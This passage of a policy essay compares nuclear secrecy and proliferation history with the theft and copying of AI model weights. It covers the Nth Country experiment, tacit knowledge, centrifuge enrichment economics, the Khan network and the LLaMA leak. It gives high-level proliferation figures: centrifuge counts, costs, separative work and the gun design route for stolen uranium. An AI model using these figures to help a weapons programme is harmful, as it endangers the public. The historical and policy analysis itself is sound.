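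The Soviet and British figures show that the bomb was not quick to copy, even with a detailed description or a group of experienced people. Both countries were building plants to make fissile material while they worked on the design, so the figures don't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

### Information that is born secret

The 1946 Act also created a legal category called restricted data for certain information about nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category. Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a classified document. Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States commits a crime, and the government can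 ask a court to stop them beforehand. In 1976 the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the work.

Zhang and Henderson make the legal argument that the rule might even cover an open-weight AI model, one whose weights anyone may download, if users could extract nuclear design information from it.

The government's best-known attempt to enforce the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb from interviews, public documents and unclassified factory tours. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to publish his article. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the article combined concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v.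 Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on March 9 and a preliminary injunction later that month.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped its case in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, another amateur, who had reached similar conclusions. *The Progressive* then ran the article unaltered in its November issue, as Morland recounts.

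The case probably spread the information further than the magazine alone would have. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that it drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's guesses. It also made the subject a civil liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because someone had declassified it by mistake.

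The government had warned that the article would speed up proliferation by helping foreign powers, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report of the time. It is hard to find a country that the article helped. The idea it described is useless to a country that cannot make a fission bomb. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to, and both had made fission bombs first.

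### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began testing how far a newcomer could get toward building one with public information. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the experiment, although government reviewers have removed much of the text. Analysts at the time used "Nth country" to mean whichever country might get the bomb next.

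The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just completed doctorates in physics. They worked on the project half-time from May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer who had also just completed a doctorate, joined them full-time in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion.

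The three physicists had to design a bomb with a "militarily significant yield" that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. They could use any unclassified source. They could also ask laboratory staff for calculations and the results of hypothetical experiments, but only in writing, so that no one's reaction would give them a clue. The staff answered only what they were asked. The laboratory gave the physicists security clearances because anything they invented would be restricted data, but it forbade them to look at secrets. They also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacturing from the problem.

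They first had to choose between a uranium gun and plutonium implosion, because their imaginary budget covered only one material. They chose plutonium, partly because they thought it a better long-term investment and partly because implosion was "a more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". They later acknowledged that they could have finished a gun design much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

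The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted its final one in 1966. The laboratory tested that design on paper in April 1967. The effort took three man-years, almost half of which went to writing reports, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the three knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Selden on their method: "You just go to the library and you start looking under all the subjects". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, Frank, who oversaw the experiment, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it and placed these three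 in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

An appendix to the 1967 report estimates what the country would need besides a design:

| Part of the programme | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Designing the bomb | 3 man-years |
| Running a plant to make 5 to 10 bombs a year | About 400 staff |
| Producing about 50 kg of plutonium a year | About $60 million to build the reactor and processing plants, and about $10 million a year to run them |

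Plutonium was by far the largest expense. The construction cost of the plutonium plants is roughly $600 million in today's money, and their output of 50 kg a year is about six significant quantities. Even at a generous $50,000 per man-year, the design would have cost $150,000, or a quarter of one per cent of the cost of building the plants. This leaves out the laboratory's help, but including it would not change the comparison much. Stealing the finished design would therefore have saved the country very little money.

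The plutonium estimate relies partly on the prices of commercial power reactors. A country trying to do the same today would also have to get past export controls that did not exist in 1967.

### Whether the design would have worked

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argued in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that nothing declassified showed that the design would have worked, although commentators often cite the experiment as proof that designing a bomb is easy. The government had removed the predicted yield and the main conclusions. In what remained of their review, Eby and Germain reported that their more detailed calculations disagreed with the designers' numbers, and they called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, but described this as a hunch.

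Dobson remembered a more favourable verdict. He told *The Guardian* in 2003 that Frank had told the designers after their last briefing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein replied that the phrase could cover anything from one kiloton to more than ten. Dobson was also relying on a memory more than thirty years old.

Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 support Dobson's side. A State Department notice from the time invited officials to a briefing on what it called a "workable" design. Frank said when introducing that briefing that the experiment's success was unclassified but nearly all the details were secret, according to the text Dobson and colleagues reproduced in 1969. So people other than the designers also thought the bomb would work. However, the laboratory was relying on calculations.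 The design would probably have exploded, but its yield is still secret, so people outside the government can only guess how powerful the explosion would have been.

The answer matters less for the second premise than it might seem, because Wellerstein's doubts concern implosion. The gun design is simpler, and the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test, although Dennis attributes the lack of a test to a shortage of uranium-235. A country with enough highly enriched uranium could use the gun design and avoid implosion, the problem that appealed to the three physicists.

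### The skill that documents leave out

The rule that any material could be made into any shape removed much of the difficulty of building a bomb. Frank told the briefing audiences that stolen blueprints might reveal some basic facts, but that most technical people thought conveying understanding was much harder and at least as important.

MacKenzie and Spinardi developed this point into a theory of why the bomb has spread slowly. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and personal contact. Riding a bicycle is their standard example, because most people who can do it could not write instructions that would be enough for a beginner to ride. If building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, anyone who obtains a blueprint still has to redevelop the skill needed to use it. This would be a second barrier alongside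 the shortage of material.

Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

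The paper also draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers said that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design and given up. The designers had a motive to stress judgement and experience, because a proposed ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. But staff who supported a ban did not deny that such knowledge mattered.

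The historical cases are suggestive but less clear. When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two test bombs failed, one too weakly to destroy the tower that held it. But Livermore had deliberately tried an unproven design, which partly explains the failures. American officials said China gave Pakistan a bomb design that China had already tested, and Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master it.

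Dennis adds that, according to news reports, China also gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If these reports are right, the case counts against the second premise, because Pakistan would have had both a proven design and the material, and would still have been delayed by a lack of skill.

Good evidence suggests that the skill barrier is not very high. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that, after the United States, every country whose first test they knew about seems to have succeeded at its first attempt. North Korea's weak first explosion in 2006 is a later exception. They also accept that a country can learn some of the necessary skills from civilian nuclear power and buy equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. They could not rule out that a crude bomb would need much less skill, because every programme they studied in detail had wanted something better.

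Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the work. The second premise therefore needs a small correction. Leaked designs did limited damage mostly because material was hard to get, and partly because skill was too. A stolen AI model may require much less new skill, since its abilities are already in the file.

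### What secrecy achieved

The clearest effect of nuclear secrecy was to delay other countries' bombs. It did not stop any country that was determined to build one and had the means. If Holloway's estimate is right, complete secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by another year or two.

Secrecy also raised costs, because a country that cannot read another's results has to repeat all the measurements and may have to try several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did. The Smyth Report saved later programmes some of that expense, so its publication may have been worth more to them than any single measurement.

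A third effect was uncertainty. By 1991 Iraq had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted, but its designers still had not settled on a design. They doubted they could make a good implosion small enough to fit on a missile, so they compensated with a core so close to exploding by accident that one inspector would not have wanted to be around "if it fell off the edge of this desk".

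These effects are hard to separate from those of missing skill, because secrecy worked partly by keeping skilled people apart. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, so banning conversation may protect it better than classifying documents. Soviet experts helped China with its nuclear industry in the 1950s, but Chinese scientists remembered the weapon designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of these designers left behind shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese could still read. China tested its first bomb four years later.

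Secrecy was therefore one of several protections, and a fairly weak one that worked best in combination with the others. A programme that has to rediscover a design needs more people and more time, and during that time it also has to build or buy the means of making fissile material. That gives foreign intelligence agencies more to notice and other governments longer to respond. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed even South Africa's covert programme in reasonable detail, although the programme was small and took some short cuts.

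## How much the material barrier explains

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the technology for making fissile material came within reach of most states decades ago. If he is right, the second premise is doubtful, because something other than a shortage of material must explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

### Centrifuges within reach

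Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state could build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret British and American government studies. In one such study, the company Union Carbide concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

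The first large enrichment plants made enrichment look like a huge industrial undertaking. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. It employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of this plant with a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

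Centrifuge plants can be small because each centrifuge separates isotopes much more than a diffusion stage does. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge and at most 1.004 for a diffusion stage. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a stage's product divided by the same ratio in its waste. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 multiplies the ratio of the two isotopes by about 1,250, which takes 30 to 40 centrifuge stages but well over a thousand diffusion stages.

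Kemp reports in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (US Army War College, 2014) that 14 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Getting a machine ready for mass production took 25 months on average, give or take 11. The British and American teams that started in 1960 each had at most 15 technical staff and finished in about 15 months. Australia's team of three to six people took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme.

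A plant for one bomb a year would need about 5,000 basic centrifuges. The formula for separative work gives a similar figure, because producing 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) and a basic centrifuge does roughly one SWU a year. Kemp estimates that 15 to 30 workers could build the centrifuges in a year, and notes that the British hired milkmen for their assembly line. In 1959 a German firm offered a comparable machine for the equivalent of $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost $9 million. The building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges.

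Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s".

This is impressive evidence, but "without foreign assistance" only means that nobody came to help these countries. The basic centrifuge was a Soviet design, which captured German and Austrian scientists had helped to develop. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956, and two years later the US government hired him to reproduce the machine in Virginia. It then released his reports to the public. The government soon tried to classify centrifuge research throughout the West, but by then the reports had spread around the world, and almost all the programmes that followed worked from them.

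This leak may have done more to spread the ability to make bombs than anything Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, because it made the material easier to produce. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for leaks of weapon designs than for leaks about enrichment.

### Why later bomb projects did worse

A state with a working centrifuge still has to build a bomb. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 17 projects in which political leaders had clearly committed to producing one. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those averaged about 17 years. If technology had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been easier.

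Hymans blames bad management. Scientists in the early projects largely controlled their own work, but in many later projects rulers interfered in technical decisions and chose staff for loyalty over competence. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

Kemp accepts part of this. He told MIT News that running a research programme is still hard, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed at it. Hymans's figures suggest that the problem is more common than Kemp allows. But ten projects is a small sample, and projects can fail for reasons other than management, as when the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their programmes. Hymans rejects the idea that inspections and export controls caused the slowdown, because it began in the 1970s and they were weak until the early 1990s. That seems right about inspections, but even weak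 export controls can hurt a programme that depends on imports.

### What the Khan network sold

A. Q. Khan's smuggling network sold designs, parts and advice together, which shows how much a state can gain from outside help. Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and supplier information for Pakistan, which later used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bomb.

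Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. The drawings were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was hard to make, so Pakistan had to compromise, and its machine performed worse than the simple ones other countries had developed alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same history, takes the opposite view, that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not have made centrifuges by themselves and relied on foreign procurement. This disagreement is hard to settle because all four countries had outside help, and nobody can observe how they would have done without it.

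Khan later sold the technology to others. According to Wood and colleagues, Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a sting operation. In 2004 he confessed to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea (RFE/RL, 2004).

Libya was the most ambitious customer. It made its first deals for centrifuge technology in 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, and later ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Each had about 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Workshops in several countries made parts and sent them to Dubai under false papers for repackaging. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* put Libya's purchases, which included warhead designs, at $100 million over ten years. When Libya gave up the programme in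 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates.

| Country | What it had already | What it got from Khan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A centrifuge programme | Stolen designs and supplier information | Enriched uranium for its first bomb |
| Libya | An early centrifuge programme | Centrifuges, parts and a warhead design | Never put the equipment to use |
| North Korea | A route to plutonium | Centrifuge equipment and know-how | A second route, through enriched uranium |

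Libya bought the most complete package but got the least from it. Pakistan started with incomplete drawings, but its engineers could work out what was missing. North Korea already had a source of plutonium, so Khan's help does not explain how it first got the bomb. Buying technology seems to have helped countries that could do much of the work themselves, which fits the earlier evidence about tacit knowledge.

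The network also had weapons information in electronic form. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA found that the network's members had access to a substantial amount of information on making a nuclear weapon, and the agency could not be sure who else had copies. No one is known to have built a bomb from this information. Unlike a file, which can cross a border unnoticed, a million centrifuge parts have to go through ports. Italy seized one shipment on its way to Libya in October 2003, although the Arms Control Association notes that another container on the same ship was missed.

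Buying physical goods made Khan's customers easier to catch. American intelligence missed Libya's programme for about 16 years, and a disproportionate share of what it eventually learned concerned Libya's purchases from Khan's network. A state must therefore either buy equipment, which exposes it to foreign intelligence, or develop its own, which requires a competent research programme.

### Capable states that held back

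In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A month earlier, his defence secretary had given him a secret study that expected eight new nuclear states within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built bombs. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, all appear in Kemp's history of centrifuge development, so an inability to enrich uranium poorly explains their restraint.

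Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine *Asterisk* that most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. American and Soviet allies could rely on a superpower's protection, but only if they gave up their nuclear ambitions. Governments that persisted despite export controls and inspections risked sanctions or air strikes. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more, since nearly every state has joined the NPT and most see little military or political value in nuclear weapons.

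Scholars disagree about which of these pressures mattered most. The historian Jonathan Hunt, whom Robichaud cites, emphasises bargains within alliances. The political scientist Etel Solingen focuses on domestic politics, arguing in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that governments whose support depended on trade and foreign investment had more to lose by seeking the bomb. Hymans thinks the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes and appeals to only a few unusual leaders.

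The clearest evidence comes from states that already had the material. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance. They never fully controlled those weapons, but they had highly enriched uranium and plutonium on their territory.

The objection to the second premise therefore holds for a large group of states. An inability to get fissile material does not explain why Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons.

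### What the delay is worth

Political restraint and the material barrier are partly linked, however, because pressure takes time to work and the barrier slows a weapons programme. A state that matched Kemp's averages would spend two years developing a centrifuge, another year building 5,000 of them and about a year enriching enough uranium for one bomb. Some of this work can overlap, but the state would still need several years. It would also need about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, on the figures used earlier, and a way to turn that uranium into gas.

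Other governments can use those years to offer a security guarantee or threaten to withdraw one. If Taiwan could have made a bomb in a weekend from a leaked design, American pressure would have come too late. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, similarly argues in his review of Kemp's article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that controls force states to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time solving the problems that arise. By his count, nine states are known or suspected to have broken the NPT's rules in secret, and all but Iraq and Syria stopped well short of a bomb by choice or persuasion. That count must leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, withdrew and tested a bomb. Pressure also failed in Pakistan, even though other governments discovered the programme early.

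Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. He accepts that they can hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

This reply is weakest where it assumes that other governments will notice the programme. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only about 34 years later. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American intelligence agencies were confident that China had no centrifuge technology, although Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines.

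Centrifuge plants are hard to spot because they use little energy. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical one uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Centrifuge plants also leak very little gas, so inspectors cannot detect them from more than a few kilometres away.

But other governments can know that a state wants the bomb without finding its centrifuges. Kemp observes that they detected most weapons programmes early, even though they missed most centrifuge programmes. In the 1980s, for example, they suspected Iraq's intentions without knowing about its centrifuges. Such suspicion may be enough to start diplomatic pressure, but it is a poor basis for judging how long the state needs to build a bomb.

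### Groups without a state

The material barrier is much stronger against terrorists. Kemp thinks a small engineering firm with a few dozen people could run a basic centrifuge programme, but that the task may still be beyond a loosely organised terrorist group. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could build a bomb by themselves "a fantasy".

A terrorist group would need to keep skilled staff together at a fixed site for years, obtain tonnes of uranium and avoid the police throughout. A government can order its own police to stay away, and can describe an enrichment plant as part of a civilian power programme.

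Political restraint is also a much less convincing explanation for these groups. They have no alliance to lose, and some have shown no interest in international norms. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists. It looked into mining uranium in Australia in the early 1990s but never came close to a bomb. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent its members had made. Respect for the NPT clearly did not hold the sect back, but one case cannot prove that material was the obstacle, since the sect might have failed at other stages too.

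A terrorist group's practical route is to steal or buy material that a state has already made. With 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, it would not need an enrichment programme and could attempt the simpler gun design, though that needs more uranium than implosion. The barrier against terrorists therefore consists largely of guards, locks and material accounting at existing sites. As far as anyone knows, it has held so far, but it could fail at the worst-protected site even if every other site were secure.

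### New ways to hide and to look

Newer technologies could change how long the delay lasts and who notices. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between tools that help states build bombs in secret and tools that help others find them. They measure the balance with an index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t and D(t) is everyone else's ability to detect it. A positive index favours the proliferator. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30, because most experts think detection is ahead.

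In Allison and Herzog's model, P follows an S-shaped curve, growing rapidly and then levelling off, because companies improve AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons. D rises in steps because governments have usually adopted better methods only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the problem rather than a forecast. They are right to do so, because the date at which concealment overtakes detection depends on assumed numbers.

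Their more concrete claims are easier to assess. They expect 3D printing to make some specialised parts without a conspicuous factory or an export licence. They also think AI models could replace some of the experts a programme needs, including those with tacit knowledge. Alexander Montgomery, whom they cite, is more sceptical, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Libya's unopened crates of parts support his view, but an AI model might be able to explain how to assemble such parts. AI models have also become considerably more capable since the article appeared.

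Detection is improving too. Commercial satellites photograph much of the earth every day, and software can search the images or look for suspicious patterns in trade and shipping records. Allison and Herzog also mention thermal sensors that might reveal reactors or enrichment plants. These sensors look more promising for reactors, because centrifuge plants produce so little heat. Trade records will reveal less about the independent programmes that worry Kemp than about states that buy their equipment abroad.

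None of these tools removes the need for uranium or separative work. AI and 3D printing mainly reduce the skill and specialised industry a programme requires, so they could shorten the delay for a badly run state. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a weapon in small, scattered laboratories that are hard to observe. Monitors still have the best chance of noticing a programme during material production, even if that chance is smaller than they would like.

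### A narrower second premise

The original premise overstated how much the fissile material barrier explains the small number of nuclear states. It also left out leaks of information about how to make the material. The following version fits the evidence.

*Leaks of weapon designs did limited damage because their recipients still needed fissile material. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has overcome that obstacle. Capable states could overcome it, but only with years of work that gave other governments a chance to notice and intervene, and most of those states chose not to build a bomb.*

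## Model weights as a capability that can be copied

Someone who steals a bomb design still has years of work to do, as Soviet engineers found after Klaus Fuchs passed them one. The argument holds that someone who steals an AI model's weights has much less left to do, because the weights carry the capability itself (premise 3). It also holds that weights can be copied at almost no cost and that nobody can recall the copies (premise 4).

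### What a weight file contains

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. These numbers determine the model's output for a given input, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department.

When someone types a question, a program splits the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through many layers. A much simplified layer looks like this:

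y = g(Wx)

Here x is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, g is a simple fixed function and y is the list passed to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The formula contains no chemistry and no French. The same program could run a model that writes good software and a model that writes gibberish, and the only difference between them would be the numbers in W. Training is the search for useful numbers. It starts with random weights, measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss, L) and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that makes them less wrong:

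w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this step over trillions of tokens, and the weight file stores the final numbers.

Unlike a bomb blueprint, the file is a finished product, which a computer can load and run as it is.

### Copying a trillion parameters

The size of the file follows from the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters. If a model has N parameters, each stored in b bytes, then a link that carries r bits per second transfers it in

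t = 8Nb / r seconds,

since a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Developers often store weights at lower precision than that. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and the rest is probably scaling factors and some weights kept at higher precision. The download is split into 96 files, most about 16 gigabytes, and would take about three and a half hours over the same link.

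Training a model takes far longer than copying its weights. The French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, put the training time at roughly two months. That is about 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $27 million when the model launched in October 2026. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the further training Mistral did before releasing the weights.

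A one-terabyte storage drive costs a few hundred dollars at most, so the training run cost roughly a hundred thousand times as much as the drive needed to copy the resulting weights. The ratio is probably much higher for the strongest closed models. Mistral describes its cluster as modest by the standards of the larger American laboratories.

### The skill that comes with the copy

Documents convey little of the skill that bomb designers acquire through practice. A model also acquires its skill through practice, in the loose sense that training repeatedly corrects it, but that skill is stored in a file. A copy of the file, run in the same way, immediately performs as well as the original.

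Someone who steals a model's weights does not learn how the engineers chose the training data, kept thousands of chips working together or rescued a failing training run. The thief can therefore use the model without being able to build its successor. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge still applies to making models, but much less to using them.

Using them does take some skill. It is harder than it looks from Amazon's download page for Ergo, a model the company released in December 2026, which gives a few lines of standard code for loading the model and a single command for starting a server. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily customers could at first run the model, which Amazon had optimised for its own chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked chips,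 and coordinating that many takes a specialist.

People can legally learn how to run a large model. Cloud companies run large open-weight models as a business, and the tools are free. An engineer who has served one large model has most of the experience needed to serve another, whereas very few people outside the weapons laboratories have practised implosion. A stolen closed model might depend on unusual internal software, which the thief would also have to steal or rewrite. Rewriting it would be ordinary programming, though it would take time.

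Getting good results from a running model takes further skill. Much of a coding agent's performance depends on the software around the model, which gives it tools and controls what information it receives. Franzen notes that scores on one software-engineering test vary with this configuration. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7 per cent for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon (2026) measured 63.3 per cent. For Mistral Large 4, Mistral reported 41 per cent and Amazon measured 30.1 per cent. The second gap suggests that an inexperienced user could get noticeably worse results from a model than its developer does. It does not show how well a motivated thief would do, because Amazon had little reason to maximise the performance of a rival's model and may have tested a different version.

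The user also needs whatever skill the task itself demands. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but it can't hold the pipette.

Premise 3 still holds with these qualifications. The weights contain the results of training, which is the expensive part of making a model, and the skill needed to run them is common enough that acquiring it would delay a competent group by only weeks or months.

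### Weights and enriched uranium compared

The table compares model weights with highly enriched uranium.

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible: more material needs more uranium and more enrichment | A few hours and a storage drive |
| Counting | Inspectors can weigh and sample it | Nobody can count the copies |
| Detection | Instruments can pick up its radiation at close range, though shielding can hide it | A file gives off nothing, and encryption makes it look like any other data |
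| Recall | A state can dilute it or ship it abroad, and inspectors can check | A holder can promise to delete a copy but can't prove that no other exists |
| Ageing | Loses about 0.1 per cent of its uranium-235 in a million years | The numbers do not change, but newer models overtake them |

The uranium column assumes that a state lets inspectors in, which Iran has largely stopped doing.

Of the methods of nuclear control, counting fails most completely when applied to model weights. Suppose a developer has one copy of a model at the start of the month and a thief copies it. The developer still has one copy at the end of the month, so the safeguards equation gives zero material unaccounted for, and an inspector would see no sign of theft.

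A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a file on a seized computer is the stolen model, but it cannot show how many other copies exist. Any change to the weights also changes the fingerprint.

Training a large model is easier to detect than copying its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Copying the finished weights produces no comparable signal. The developer might notice a terabyte leaving its own network, but once the copy has left, no outsider is in a position to detect it.

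### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights happened in early 2023. On February 24, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted to let researchers study the models without releasing them to everyone, so it reviewed applications for access case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent is a system in which everyone who downloads a file also helps to pass it on.

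Training the largest model took 2,048 chips about three weeks, or roughly a million chip-hours. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 17 minutes.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the files. This removed some pages, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Within weeks, programmers had written software that ran the smaller models on ordinary laptops. In June, when Meta could no longer control who had the model, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risks.

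This is good evidence for premise 4. It also shows that a leak may require only one authorized recipient to share a copy. Meta had given copies to many people, and as far as anyone has established, nobody broke in.

No one has publicly traced a major harm to the LLaMA leak, but this is poor evidence about how much harm a leaked model does, because LLaMA was weak by the standards of even a year later. The harm depends on the capability that is stolen. The Soviet Union's early spying on the Manhattan Project was harmful because the project was developing an atomic bomb.

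Copied weights cannot be recalled, but a legal order could sometimes limit their use. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A legal order could make a cloud company stop hosting a leaked model. This would do more to limit a leak of a trillion-parameter model than it did for LLaMA, which people could run at home. It would not affect a government or company with its own chips.

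### Models that developers give away

In July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The release of strong models has since become a normal business strategy. Three large ones appeared in the last months of 2026:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1 trillion | Late October 2026 |
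| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | Early November 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 1.1 trillion | December 1, 2026 |

All three are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported the first release, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the second.

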